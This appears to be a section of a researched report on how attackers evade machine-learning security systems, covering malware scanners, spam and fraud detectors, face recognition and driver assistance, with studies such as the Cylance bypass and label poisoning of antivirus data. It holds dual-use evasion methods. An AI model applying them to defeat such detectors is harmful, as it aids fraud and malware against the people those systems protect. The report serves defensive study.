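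The researchers also tried training the private model on attacked files, but it then made too many mistakes on normal files. Its accuracy on those files fell from 99% to 97% when it was trained for changes of 10 bytes, and to less than 90% when it was trained for changes of 15 bytes.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of the standard encryption method AES. The private model is trained to identify files from these scrambled bytes. Its designers assumed the attacker has everything except the key. An attacker can still train models with other keys, but a change to a file that fools those models usually fails against the private one. One round had little effect on accuracy, but further rounds reduced it sharply.

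The 20% success rate applies to attackers who change 50 bytes. Most common file types have room for more than 1,000 changes, and nobody checks the bytes of an email attachment for anything odd. The defended model still made mistakes when the researchers changed very many bytes, even at random. The key also doesn't stop an attacker from testing files on Gmail itself. It removes the advantage of having the published model, which is all its designers claim.

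### Guessing from what a system is for

Some attackers have no copy of the target and little idea of how it works, but they know what it is supposed to do. Apruzzese and colleagues use an attack on speech recognition as an example of an educated guess. It comes from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers looked for the parts of a spoken command that matter most for recognising it. They used gradients to blend those parts into other audio. This technique borrows from model inversion, which uses a model to reconstruct the kind of data it learned from.

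They played the results aloud to Apple's Siri, Microsoft's Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and a product from the Chinese company iFlytek, without first querying any of them. The attack succeeded 52% of the time on average. The original audio was about nine times as powerful as the sound they had added. After one hearing, volunteers recognised the command in only 6.4% of the recordings.

Zheng and colleagues also developed an attack that uses queries, and it succeeded every time against commercial speech services. The services returned only their final transcriptions, and the attack needed roughly 30,000 queries for speech recognition. The difference between 52% and 100% doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because this attack sent sound files directly to online services, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between.

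In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a simpler guess, that driver-assistance systems can't tell a real object from a flat picture of one. A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian they projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road when an advertisement on a digital billboard showed a stop sign for an eighth of a second. The Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers of hazards, gave false warnings about projected road signs.

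The attack required no knowledge of the model, no expertise in machine learning and only a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment. The project's website describes demonstrations but gives no success rates. *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a news item from the security company Vumetric, reports that it took 0.42 seconds to trick the Tesla reliably. The eighth of a second may therefore be closer to the minimum than to the time an attacker would need for reliable results.

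Nassi and colleagues believe that, to be safe, Tesla had the car react to anything that looked like an obstacle, even if its other sensors detected nothing. If so, the attackers guessed a priority of the designers rather than a detail of the model. Such a guess could still hold after a change of algorithm, training data or features, since a carmaker can't simply tell its cars to ignore pedestrians that only the camera can see. A component designed to spot fakes would defeat the attack, however. The researchers built one that checks an object's light, context, surface and depth, and it detected 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real objects.

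Neither attack needed feedback in principle, but it would have been easy to get, since anyone can buy an Echo or rent a Tesla and practise in private. Nassi and colleagues tested how briefly a phantom could appear and still work, and a careful criminal could do the same. A phisher can't practise this way against a detector they can't see.

### Fooling models that don't exist yet

People who want to keep their faces out of recognition systems have to guess much further ahead. Some companies collect photos from the web and train models to identify the people in them. Fawkes, a free program, makes small changes to a person's photos before they go online. A model trained on the altered photos should then fail to recognise the person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera. Technically, the person in the photo is carrying out a poisoning attack.

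Fawkes, a program that alters photos to thwart face recognition, calculates its changes on known models and relies on them to work on others too. The paper *Fawkes* (2020) reports that the program worked 100% of the time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. Each service learned from altered photos and was then tested with unaltered ones. By April 2021, people had downloaded the program 500,000 times.

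Those tests covered the services of 2020. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that such a program can't offer lasting protection. Once a company has copied a photo, the photo's owner can't alter that copy, but the company can train a better model on it years later. The protection fails if even one future model isn't fooled by the alterations. In ordinary evasion, by contrast, the defender has to deploy a detector first, and the attacker can then adapt to it.

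Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photos of 530 celebrities. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a model published in March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, failed against a face-recognition model the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model OpenAI released the same month. A company could therefore defeat both tools just by updating its software, without knowing they existed.

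A company that knew about the tools wouldn't have to wait. The researchers ran the tools on public photos and trained a model to treat the altered and original versions as the same face. This model identified everyone with high accuracy, and a similar approach detected altered photos almost perfectly. Adding a secret random element to each user's changes might prevent this, but neither tool did so, and it wouldn't help against better future models.

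Fawkes' developers released a major update in April 2021, which the researchers included in their tests. An update can only protect photos that people haven't posted yet. A company can ignore the newly protected photos and train its model on older ones, since faces change slowly enough that a model trained on photos of a 20-year-old can recognise the same person at 30. Users can't check whether the protection works, because they have no access to the company's model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that some people will post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

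The argument also applies to artists who use tools such as Glaze to stop image generators from learning their style, because they have to publish their work before they know which model will train on it.

### Poisoning the labels instead

A recent attack on malware detectors also takes place before the target detector exists, but the attacker doesn't have to guess how the detector will process a file. Developers often train these detectors on files labelled by existing antivirus programs. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the future detector but can submit files to the antivirus programs and see their verdicts.

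Many antivirus programs recognise malware partly by short, specific sequences of bytes, so changing a few bytes can change how a program classifies a file while leaving the file almost the same. The attacker alters a copy of a malicious file slightly so that antivirus programs classify it as harmless, then submits many slight variations of that copy. A detector later trained on these files learns to treat anything resembling them as harmless, including the original malware. The attack also works in reverse, teaching a detector to flag someone's legitimate software.

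Fawkes makes changes that people barely notice but that must have a large effect on an unknown model. Yang and colleagues' attacker instead needs changes that make no difference to the model. Almost any detector will treat two nearly identical files as similar, whichever features it uses.

Yang and colleagues used 13 antivirus programs to label the training files for eight detectors, which covered six kinds of features. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets. With 100 poisoned files per target, the detectors misjudged 92.08% of the targets on average, and their accuracy on other files hardly changed. With only five poisoned files per target, they misjudged 56.25%. The best of six defences lowered the 92% rate only to 82%.

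The poisoned files for each target made up 0.06% of the training data, but those for all 60 targets made up 3.7%, which would be hard to hide from a careful developer. The attack also needed feedback from an antivirus program, with about 19 queries to find each important byte. The attacker therefore tests programs they have access to instead of guessing about a detector they can't see.

The results were weaker on VirusTotal, the service whose labels many developers use. The altered harmless files went from no detections to an average of 25.9, enough for most developers to label them malicious. But the altered malware still set off 29.4 antivirus engines on average, down from 52.4, so developers would have labelled it correctly. Yang and colleagues had prepared their files against only 13 antivirus engines, and VirusTotal runs more than 70. They also didn't test whether any developer would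 collect the files. A developer who removed near-duplicates or rechecked old labels might discard most of them.

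## How do hidden thresholds and layered checks change the odds?

Most experiments with stand-ins counted an attack as a success when one model gave the wrong answer. An attacker on a deployed system also has to stay on the right side of a threshold they can't see, and then get past any other checks the company runs.

### One hidden limit

An invented example shows how not knowing a threshold hurts an attacker. A fraudster has a stolen card and one chance to use it. The bank blocks any payment above a certain limit. The fraudster knows only that the limit is between 0 and 10,000 dollars, with every amount equally likely.

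A payment of *a* dollars goes through with probability 1 − *a*/10,000, so on average it is worth

*a* × (1 − *a*/10,000)

An attempt to take 2,000 dollars would succeed 80% of the time and an attempt to take 8,000 would succeed 20% of the time, so either would yield 1,600 on average. The best choice for an attacker who doesn't know the limit is 5,000, which would succeed half the time and yield 2,500 on average. An attacker who knew the limit could take exactly that amount every time and average 5,000.

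| What the fraudster has | Average gain |
|---|---|
| No information | $2,500 |
| One free test | $3,333 |
| A correct hunch that the limit is between 4,000 and 6,000 | $4,000 |
| Ten free tests | about $4,995 |
| The exact limit | $5,000 |

With a single test, the best amount to try is 6,667 dollars. If it passes, the fraudster takes that amount, and if it fails, half of it. With ten tests, the fraudster can keep halving the range, trying 5,000 first, then 2,500 or 7,500 depending on whether that fails or passes, until the limit is known to within about 10 dollars. But an educated guess can be worth more than a test. A fraudster who correctly suspects that the limit is between 4,000 and 6,000 can take 4,000 without any risk.

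The ten tests work only if every answer is clear and correct and testing carries no penalty. Suppose the true limit is 8,000 dollars, but the bank blocks the first test, for 5,000, for another reason, such as the shop's location. The fraudster concludes that the limit is below 5,000, passes the other nine tests and settles for just under 5,000, giving up more than 3,000 dollars.

Real limits also vary, so an amount that passes on one card could fail on another. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) explains that card-fraud systems judge a payment partly by the recent history of the card and the payment terminal, which a thief usually can't see.

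### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, whose group included a researcher from Facebook's parent company Meta, describe the site's defence against spam as a funnel with four layers. Each layer asks a different question about an action such as posting a picture:

- **Automation:** is a script or bot doing this?
- **Access:** did the user get the account honestly, or is it fake or stolen?
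- **Activity:** does the account behave like a normal user's, for example in how fast it acts and whom it contacts?
- **Application:** does the content itself break the rules, for example by showing nudity?

Most research on evasion deals only with the last of these. Facebook regards it as the last line of defence, and expects most of what reaches it to be small-scale violations by real people. The other layers rely largely on standard security practice, some of which may not need machine learning. The automation layer also stops attackers from testing the system many times in a short period.

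A separate step then chooses the response. Facebook may ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait and see. The same post can draw different responses at different times, for reasons the spammer can't control. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible and has to try many different changes.

Criminals can put their effort into evading the wrong safeguard. *A check-fraud ring's playbook, and how banks caught on* (Pape, 2026) describes a Florida ring that drilled its recruits in avoiding bank alerts, but an analyst said the fraudsters were "guarding the wrong door".

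### Multiplying the layers

Apruzzese and colleagues don't say how often spam gets past each layer. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer independently lets spam through with probability 0.7. The chance of passing all four is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so an attacker who usually gets past any single layer would still fail about three times out of four.

The same numbers show how hard it is to learn from a failure. If the layers act in order, automation would account for 39% of the blocked posts, access for 28%, activity for 19% and application for 14%. A spammer who altered the picture after every block would be addressing the cause of the block about one time in seven.

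But the layers are not independent. Several of them are likely to flag a script that posts from an account created yesterday, while a person who patiently uses a stolen account by hand may pass the first three. If the same 70% of posts passed every layer, the overall pass rate would be 70%, and three of the layers would add nothing. Defenders therefore gain most from checks that catch different attackers.

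Facebook's layers also share information, which helps the defence. When an account looks suspicious but not enough to block, the access layer can have the activity layer allow it fewer actions. If the 70% came from testing each layer separately, this sharing would push the combined rate below 24%.

Repeated attempts also affect one another's odds. Ten copies of a post from one account share the same weaknesses, and each failure gives Facebook more reason to distrust the account. If a spammer has a 24% chance per post, the chance of getting at least one of ten posts through is therefore lower than the 94% it would be if the attempts were independent.

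### When failed tests have a price

Researchers usually measure the cost of an attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for security systems, because uploading a harmless photo costs an attacker almost nothing, whereas an upload that the system flags as forbidden may cost them the account. They propose counting the two separately:

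total cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × cost of being flagged

The "eggs" come from a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using as few eggs as possible. The fraudster's search for the card limit is the same problem if each blocked payment counts as a broken egg. To find the limit to within about 10 dollars, the fraudster has to choose among 1,024 possible steps.

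| Search method | Tests | Blocked payments |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the range each time | 10 | about 5 |
| Climb in large steps, then in small ones | up to about 64 | up to 2 |
| Climb one small step at a time | up to about 1,000 | 1 |

Repeated halving uses the fewest tests, but about half of them fail. In the single-payment example, knowing the limit is worth an extra 2,500 dollars, so five blocked payments would cancel the gain if each cost the fraudster 500 dollars. Raising the amount slowly avoids most of the failures, but hundreds of small payments on one card would look odd. And if the bank cancels the card after the first failure, the fraudster can no longer use it, even after learning its limit.

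Card thieves often make test payments to find out which stolen cards still work. Komando (2026) warns consumers about these tiny charges in *That random $1 charge isn’t a glitch*. But thieves can't learn from a one-dollar charge where a limit of several thousand dollars lies.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how often image classifiers flag queries from attacks that use only the classifier's decision. In each of the established attacks they tested, the classifier flagged at least half of the queries. RayS, the attack that needed the fewest queries, took 328 for a typical image, and the classifier flagged 244 of them. These attacks search along the boundary between allowed and forbidden images, so their queries often land on the forbidden side.

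The researchers then redesigned several attacks to approach the boundary from the harmless side, as in the slow climb. This cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 but increased the total number of queries. The redesigned RayS, which limits how far any one pixel can change, needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries as the original. The redesigned attacks that limit the overall size of the change needed 350 to 1,420 times as many, and the researchers doubt that these are practical.

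The researchers also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack used 225 queries for a typical image, 172 of which were flagged. The redesigned version used 311, but only 79 were flagged. Meta's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations, so they estimated that an attacker on a platform with those rules would need about 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the redesigned one.

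This is a rough estimate of the accounts needed for one image. The commercial detector carried no penalty for flagged queries, so the researchers never had to replace an account. A patient attacker could reuse accounts once the one-day restriction ended. But the estimate leaves out Facebook's other layers and any system that looks for long runs of nearly identical uploads.

The penalty can also depend on who the attacker is. According to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*, internal Meta documents show that the company blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. If the same rule applied to images, an account allowed that many strikes could make all 172 flagged queries without being blocked.

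### What partial knowledge is worth against a bank

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing parts of a bank's defence. They used about a million real transfers from one banking group, dated between 2012 and 2015, and added artificial frauds designed with the bank's experts.

In this study, the attacker has malware on a customer's device, so they can see a month of past transfers and make new ones. They choose only the amount and time of each transfer. Before sending one, they check it on a stand-in model and drop it if the model classifies it as fraudulent. The bank's staff can inspect about 1% of transfers, so each detector flags the 1% it ranks as most suspicious instead of using a fixed threshold.

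The table shows the results when the attacker planned to take five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 customers. The bank "noticed" an attack on a customer if it flagged any of the transfers from that customer's account.

| What the attacker knows | Random forest: transfers passed | Random forest: attacks noticed | Neural network: transfers passed | Neural network: attacks noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
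| Nothing about the detector, but has the bank's older data | 62% | 68% | 88% | 22% |
| The training data | 59% | 66% | 87% | 24% |
| The features | 65% | 66% | 93% | 17% |
| Everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Partial knowledge made little difference. An attacker who had the detector's training data did slightly worse than one with the older data, and knowing the features helped by only a few percentage points. With complete knowledge, every transfer passed, because the attacker's stand-in was an exact copy of the detector, including its threshold. The attacker could test each transfer privately and send only those that were certain to pass.

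Against the random forest, complete knowledge made the attacker safer but did not increase the amount stolen. The fully informed attacker made 32% of the planned transfers and stole €7.7 million, while the attacker who knew nothing about the detector made 70% and stole €8.1 million. With twenty smaller transfers of €2,500 per customer, however, complete knowledge more than doubled the amount stolen, from about €650,000 to €1.58 million. The less informed attackers' totals are too high because they count every transfer the detector passed, even from accounts that a bank might have frozen after an earlier alarm.

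The study doesn't show that partial knowledge is worthless in general. Even the least informed attacker had real data from the same bank and a month of the victim's history, and their guessed features, such as the number and total value of recent transfers, resembled the real ones. Any attacker who had both the right features and the right training data also knew the algorithm and its settings, so the results don't show which missing piece kept the others from a perfect score.

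The choice of detector mattered more than partial knowledge did. The least informed attacker got at least 98% of transfers past a detector that used logistic regression, and 75% to 95% past BankSealer, a system the bank used. Much of this fraud would have escaped detection without any effort to evade. In an earlier test with no evasion, logistic regression caught only 46% of the artificial frauds, and BankSealer caught 11.5%, with settings that the bank's analysts had chosen mainly to catch transfers from abroad.

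Carminati and colleagues consider the attack very risky for a real criminal who lacks complete knowledge. An attacker with a 68% chance of being noticed on each account could expect to be caught soon and could face prosecution. The attacker would also need a bank's private data, which is hard to get.

### Learning while stealing

Lunghi and colleagues studied a card thief who has no data to train on, so every attempted payment is both a test and an attack. A program chose the details of each payment, saw whether it passed and adjusted its next choice. It faced both a trained model and a rule that rejected any payment with an unusually high or low value for any feature.

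On simulated card payments, with the history of the card and terminal hidden, the program got past a neural network in 80% of its first 300 attempts and 97% of 4,000. Against a random forest, the rates were 24% and 28%, only slightly better than the 18% of ordinary frauds that the random forest already missed. About 2,900 of the 4,000 attempts against the random forest failed. A thief would normally lose a card with each failure, but the experiment didn't limit the supply of cards.

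The gap was smaller on real payments from 2013. When the program could see but not change a quarter of the features, and could neither see nor change another half, its success rate over 4,000 attempts was 64% against the random forest and 96% against the neural network. Random forests resisted best in both bank studies, but they may not do so everywhere. *FraudBench* (2026) describes research on attacking fraud detectors as fragmented across datasets, model types and measures of success.

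Real thieves may not try very hard to imitate the cardholder. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to make their first payment with a newly stolen card without considering the cardholder's habits. That payment would be a blind guess, though perhaps a sensible one if the bank is likely to cancel the card soon anyway.

Clear public accounts of fraudsters searching for a bank's limit step by step are hard to find, and banks have little reason to publish them. PYMNTS's *Fraudsters Leave Patterns, and AWS Wants AI to Follow Them* (2026) reports that fraudsters can spread an attack across many accounts and devices, and change it faster than banks can rewrite their defences. A fraudster who spreads out the attempts loses less when one fails. Banks are responding by looking for sequences of behaviour and connections, as well as suspicious features of single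 payments. A fraudster who had found the limit for one payment would then have to guess what pattern of payments the bank considers normal.

### Making up for bad guesses with volume

Unlike the fraudster with one card, a spammer may not need a good guess. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sending a million messages costs 100 dollars and one in every 20,000 delivered messages leads to a sale worth 50 dollars. If 24% get through, the spammer makes 12 sales and takes in 600 dollars. The spammer would still break even if the filter stopped 96% of the messages.

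Better knowledge would still help the spammer, since getting every message through would bring in 2,500 dollars, 1,900 more than guessing. But if finding out how the filter works costs more than that extra 1,900, the spammer does better to keep guessing. The experiments with good words showed that a spammer may need thousands of test messages to improve on a guess.

Posting in volume lets spammers succeed despite poor guesses about content, but it also makes their methods harder to hide. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a single spam post earns very little on average, so spammers have to post a lot, usually with automated tools. Ordinary users don't behave like that, which gives the automation and activity layers something to detect. A spammer who posted rarely and carefully imitated a normal user would be much harder to catch, but would earn too little to justify the effort. Apruzzese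 and colleagues therefore think it acceptable for the activity layer to miss such spammers.

A company can also make guessing easier by setting its threshold high. Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems calculate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud, according to internal documents described in a 2025 Reuters investigation by Horwitz and Tham. Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, according to one of the documents. Much of the fraud came from advertisers whom Meta's systems had already flagged as suspicious.

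A high threshold protects honest advertisers from mistaken bans, but Meta also had money at stake. Fortune (2025) reports that the company set a limit of about $135 million on the revenue it was willing to lose by acting against suspicious advertisements.

Scammers didn't need to know about the 95% threshold to benefit from it. An advertiser that the system scored as 80% likely to be a fraud could have made several bad guesses about how to look legitimate and still stayed in business. Meta charged such advertisers higher rates as a penalty, which gave them some feedback. But advertising prices change for many reasons, and a scammer who saw only the bill might not have known about the fraud score.

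## How do attackers find out what they would otherwise have to guess?

Some attackers can read a company's patents, take its software apart, or pay a small fee to test their malware on dozens of antivirus products before releasing it. Some of these methods are known only from researchers' demonstrations, and criminals may seldom use them. A scammer who sees only a higher advertising bill, by contrast, learns very little about a fraud detector.

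### Taking an antivirus product apart

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two people at the Sydney security company made most malware look harmless to Cylance, an antivirus product built around a neural network. They said they were not AI experts. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes one of them, Adi Ashkenazy, as saying that the analysis, the attack and the blog post took about a week in total. They chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but it was harder to obtain.

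The researchers got a rough outline of the system from patents and public talks. One source described the engine as an "ensemble", meaning a group of models, and they found a component with a similar name in the software. They learned nearly everything else from the product itself. With detailed logging switched on, it recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. The code showed that the product measured about 7,000 features, and the researchers worked out how to run the scoring component separately. They could then test any file in private, as often as they liked, and see its exact score.

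Many of the features depended on whether a file contained certain pieces of text, but the product stored that text in a scrambled form, so they still had to guess which text would make a file score as harmless. They also found a list of a few dozen exceptions that could overrule the model's score, including one for a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance had once misjudged the game and later retrained the model to accept it, leaving the model biased towards the game's text. So they bought the game and added text from it to a well-known hacking tool, which raised the tool's score from −852 to +999.

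Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of queries to find the best innocent words. The Skylight researchers found theirs with one educated guess, but only after the product's list of exceptions had narrowed the choice to a few dozen candidates.

The added text worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. On a larger set of 384 malicious files, it succeeded more than 83% of the time, according to Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass*. Adding the text several times to each file raised this to 88.54%. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, reports that the text succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. The difference may not matter much to an attacker with a copy of the product, who can test files and release only those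 that pass.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied three days after Skylight's post that the attack was "not a universal bypass", because it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. But Skylight's researchers had also run altered malware on computers protected by Cylance, and nothing stopped it. Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

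The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop this particular text, but thought attackers could almost certainly exploit the remaining features. It also thought the researchers' method would probably expose similar weaknesses in other companies' products.

Cylance then asked a testing company, SE Labs, to try the same technique and some others on the updated product. According to BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the product detected every altered file, though the announcement doesn't give the number of files. A day later, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition. Both reports could be right, since SE Labs had tested the business edition, which the Skylight researchers couldn't check.

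PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* sorts the case by the categories of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. It lists six steps and labels the whole case an exercise. Only one step is reconnaissance, or gathering information about a target, which seems a fair measure of how much the patents and talks contributed. Few companies publish as much as Google did with the model behind Gmail's file checks.

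Criminals use public information, but the clearest examples concern their victims. In 2022 someone leaked almost two years of internal chats from Conti, a gang that broke into companies' networks and demanded ransoms. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that Conti paid for services that identify who is behind an internet address, which helped it pick out infected computers in large companies. One member also asked for subscriptions to business databases that list companies' earnings, insurance and board members. A manager told the gang's technical staff to study a test version of Windows 11 before its release. The chats show that the gang did this kind of research, but not that anyone there read patents on malware detectors.

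### Scores in returned emails

Proofpoint's email filter recorded its scores in each message's headers, the technical lines that email programs usually hide, so that customers could see how it had judged their mail. If a message was addressed to someone who didn't exist, a mail server after the filter could return it to the sender with the scores still in it.

*CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database of software flaws, describes how an attacker could collect scores from the headers and use them to train a copy of Proofpoint's model. The attacker could then study the copy and write emails that the real filter would score more favourably. The returned messages let outsiders query a system that should have been invisible to them, and they revealed scores, not just a yes or no.

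Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argues that the copy would be of limited use. The score came from an intermediate stage of the company's spam engine, and the filter didn't use it directly to block anything. Most customers also had a newer engine that continually adjusted its scoring for each recipient. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes and used other tools to look for malware.

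A sender with a perfect copy of the toy filter's weights could get an email's score down to 2.5, below the threshold of 3. If a second engine added one point because this recipient never receives such mail, the email would score 3.5 and the filter would block it, which the sender could not have predicted from the copy.

But Proofpoint gives no test results, and even an incomplete copy can be useful. Wording that lowers the intermediate score would presumably help against customers who had only the older engine. The company says all versions of its main email product were affected, though it rates the severity at 3.7 out of 10. It advised customers to reject mail for nonexistent recipients at the filter, so that no other server would send it back. They could also remove the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint says does not affect how well the filter works.

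Neither Proofpoint nor the database mentions any criminal who used the leaked scores. A criminal might have been hard to spot, since spammers often write to addresses that don't exist. For now, the case is evidence only of what researchers could do with leaked scores.

### Trying out malware in private

The evidence that criminals test their malware on security products is much stronger, and some of it comes from a criminal trial.

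VirusTotal shares the files it scans with security companies, so a criminal who uploads new malware there risks helping them detect it. Counter-antivirus services also check a file with many antivirus programs, but promise not to share it.

Scan4You was one of the largest counter antivirus services. It ran from 2009 and had at least thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States. The developer of Citadel, a program that infected more than 11 million computers, connected it directly to Scan4You so that Citadel's users could test their versions without visiting the website.

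The service's operator, Ruslans Bondars, appealed his conviction, arguing that he had built Scan4You for legitimate purposes. In *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict. His partner had testified that the two also used the service to develop their own malware.

Testing on Scan4You was cheap. Trend Micro, a security company that spent years tracking the service, reports in *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* that it charged 15 cents for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans, each with more than 35 antivirus engines. Lowd and Meek's most thorough spammer made about 69,000 queries, which would fit within a month's subscription. An attacker can lose an account when a test fails on Facebook, but a failed test on Scan4You cost only a fraction of a cent at the monthly rate.

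Some gangs ran private versions of such services. They had to maintain around a hundred virtual computers with different antivirus products, keep the products up to date and stop them from reporting back to their makers. A shared service let criminals without the time or skill for this test their malware just as thoroughly. Trend Micro estimates that Scan4You earned only about $15,000 a month in 2013.

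Other services continued after Scan4You closed in 2017. In May 2025, authorities in the United States, the Netherlands and Finland shut down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. Suspects in a wider investigation of malware gangs had commonly used such services. The police also set up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users. In January 2026, Dutch authorities announced the arrest of a man suspected of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026).

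The same operation closed three websites that offered "crypting", or disguising malware so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* explains that criminals used the two kinds of service together. They could disguise a file, scan it and, if necessary, disguise it again.

The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* quotes FBI court filings that link a developer of the Ryuk ransomware to accounts at several testing and crypting services. The filings also connect one of the crypting sites, which disguised malware, to at least 37 other investigations. That figure is not a direct count of criminals who tested their malware.

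Richer gangs can buy the security products themselves. Krebs on Security reports that Conti set aside several thousand dollars a month for security tools, some to test its malware continuously and others to protect its own computers and watch its staff. A budget of $5,000 a month would have been about 0.03% of the $180 million or more that the gang took in during 2021.

KELA (2022), an intelligence company that analysed Conti's leaked chats, found that the gang had tried to test products from VMware Carbon Black and Sophos. Jones gives Sophos's account in *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers*. Conti began with a free trial. In May 2020 it tried to buy the full product in the name of an invented company in Kyiv, but gave up when Sophos asked for a video call. According to Jones, the chats show that Conti wanted the full product because Sophos was blocking parts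 of its malware and the gang hadn't found a way round it.

A determined buyer may get past such checks. Conti later spent $60,000 to obtain Cobalt Strike, a tool for testing network security that is supposed to be sold only to approved customers. About half the money apparently went to a legitimate company that secretly bought the licence for the gang.

None of this shows how much malware its makers test before release. The police and prosecutors also had reason to stress the importance of the services they had closed. But thousands of users and a built-in connection in a widely used malware program suggest that testing was routine, at least for the more organised criminals.

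### What a private copy leaves out

An installed antivirus product contains the features, weights and thresholds that its customers' computers use, but an attacker doesn't need to know them. They can alter a file until the product accepts it, without finding out why, or whether a model or a list of known malware had been blocking it. Each alteration may still be a guess, as in the evasion competitions, but a wrong guess only means spending time on another.

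However, many products also consult the company's own servers, which an attacker can't install. If the attacker tests a product while it is connected to those servers, each test may reveal the malware to the company, but testing it without the connection covers only part of the product.

Scan4You's operators ran into this problem when they started checking web addresses as well as files. They usually stopped the antivirus programs from reporting on scanned files, but Trend Micro's product could judge a web address only by sending it to Trend Micro's servers. For years, the company recorded the addresses that criminals were checking. Trend Micro says Scan4You had promised its users that it would send no reports to antivirus companies and, as far as Trend Micro knows, never warned them that the addresses were reaching the company.

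Trend Micro had first noticed the checks in 2012, while following a group that infected computers through malicious web pages. Minutes before the group began using a new address, someone in Latvia would check whether Trend Micro already blocked it. The logs of these test queries are very clear evidence that the attackers weren't guessing. Investigators got them only because the test depended on a server the attackers didn't control.

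A phisher can use such a check to learn whether a company has already blocked an address, but would still have to guess whether a detector that examines the page's logo and layout will flag the page an hour later.

A test result can also go out of date. When Cylance fixed its product in July 2019, it corrected the scoring on its servers first and updated customers' computers over the following days. During those days, an attacker's installed copy could have passed a file that Cylance's servers would have caught. Companies can also learn from attackers' tests. Jones says that Sophos doesn't try to keep criminals out of its free trials, partly because blocking them could shut out honest customers and partly because their tests provide useful intelligence.

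Human analysts are even harder to test against. Cylance, for example, also sold a monitoring service whose analysts looked for and responded to attacks on customers' computers. An attacker can't privately test many versions of a file on those analysts.

Private testing can still help an attacker considerably. Suppose an installed scanner accepts one in ten disguised versions of a malicious file, and an independent check on the company's servers accepts half of the versions that reach it. An untested version gets past both checks 5% of the time. If the attacker tests versions on the scanner first and releases only one that passes, it gets through 50% of the time, because the only remaining uncertainty is the server check, which the attacker couldn't test.

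### How often outsiders have access

The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives some idea of how often outsiders can access a system without taking it apart. The researchers recruited respondents between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI professionals. Just over half of the respondents worked at companies that were already using models. About three-quarters of the companies were headquartered in Europe or North America.

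| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting inputs to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing the model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| The training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |

Only 4.1% of respondents let outsiders both have the model and submit inputs to it, which many attacks in research papers require. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model to themselves. For most of these systems, an attacker would have to rely on queries or a stand-in. The other respondents skipped the question or gave a different answer.

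Making a good stand-in may be easier than the table suggests. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) said they started from someone else's model and trained it further, and an attacker may be able to get the same starting model. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, about 17% had still taken more than half of it from public sources, although 47.1% had taken none.

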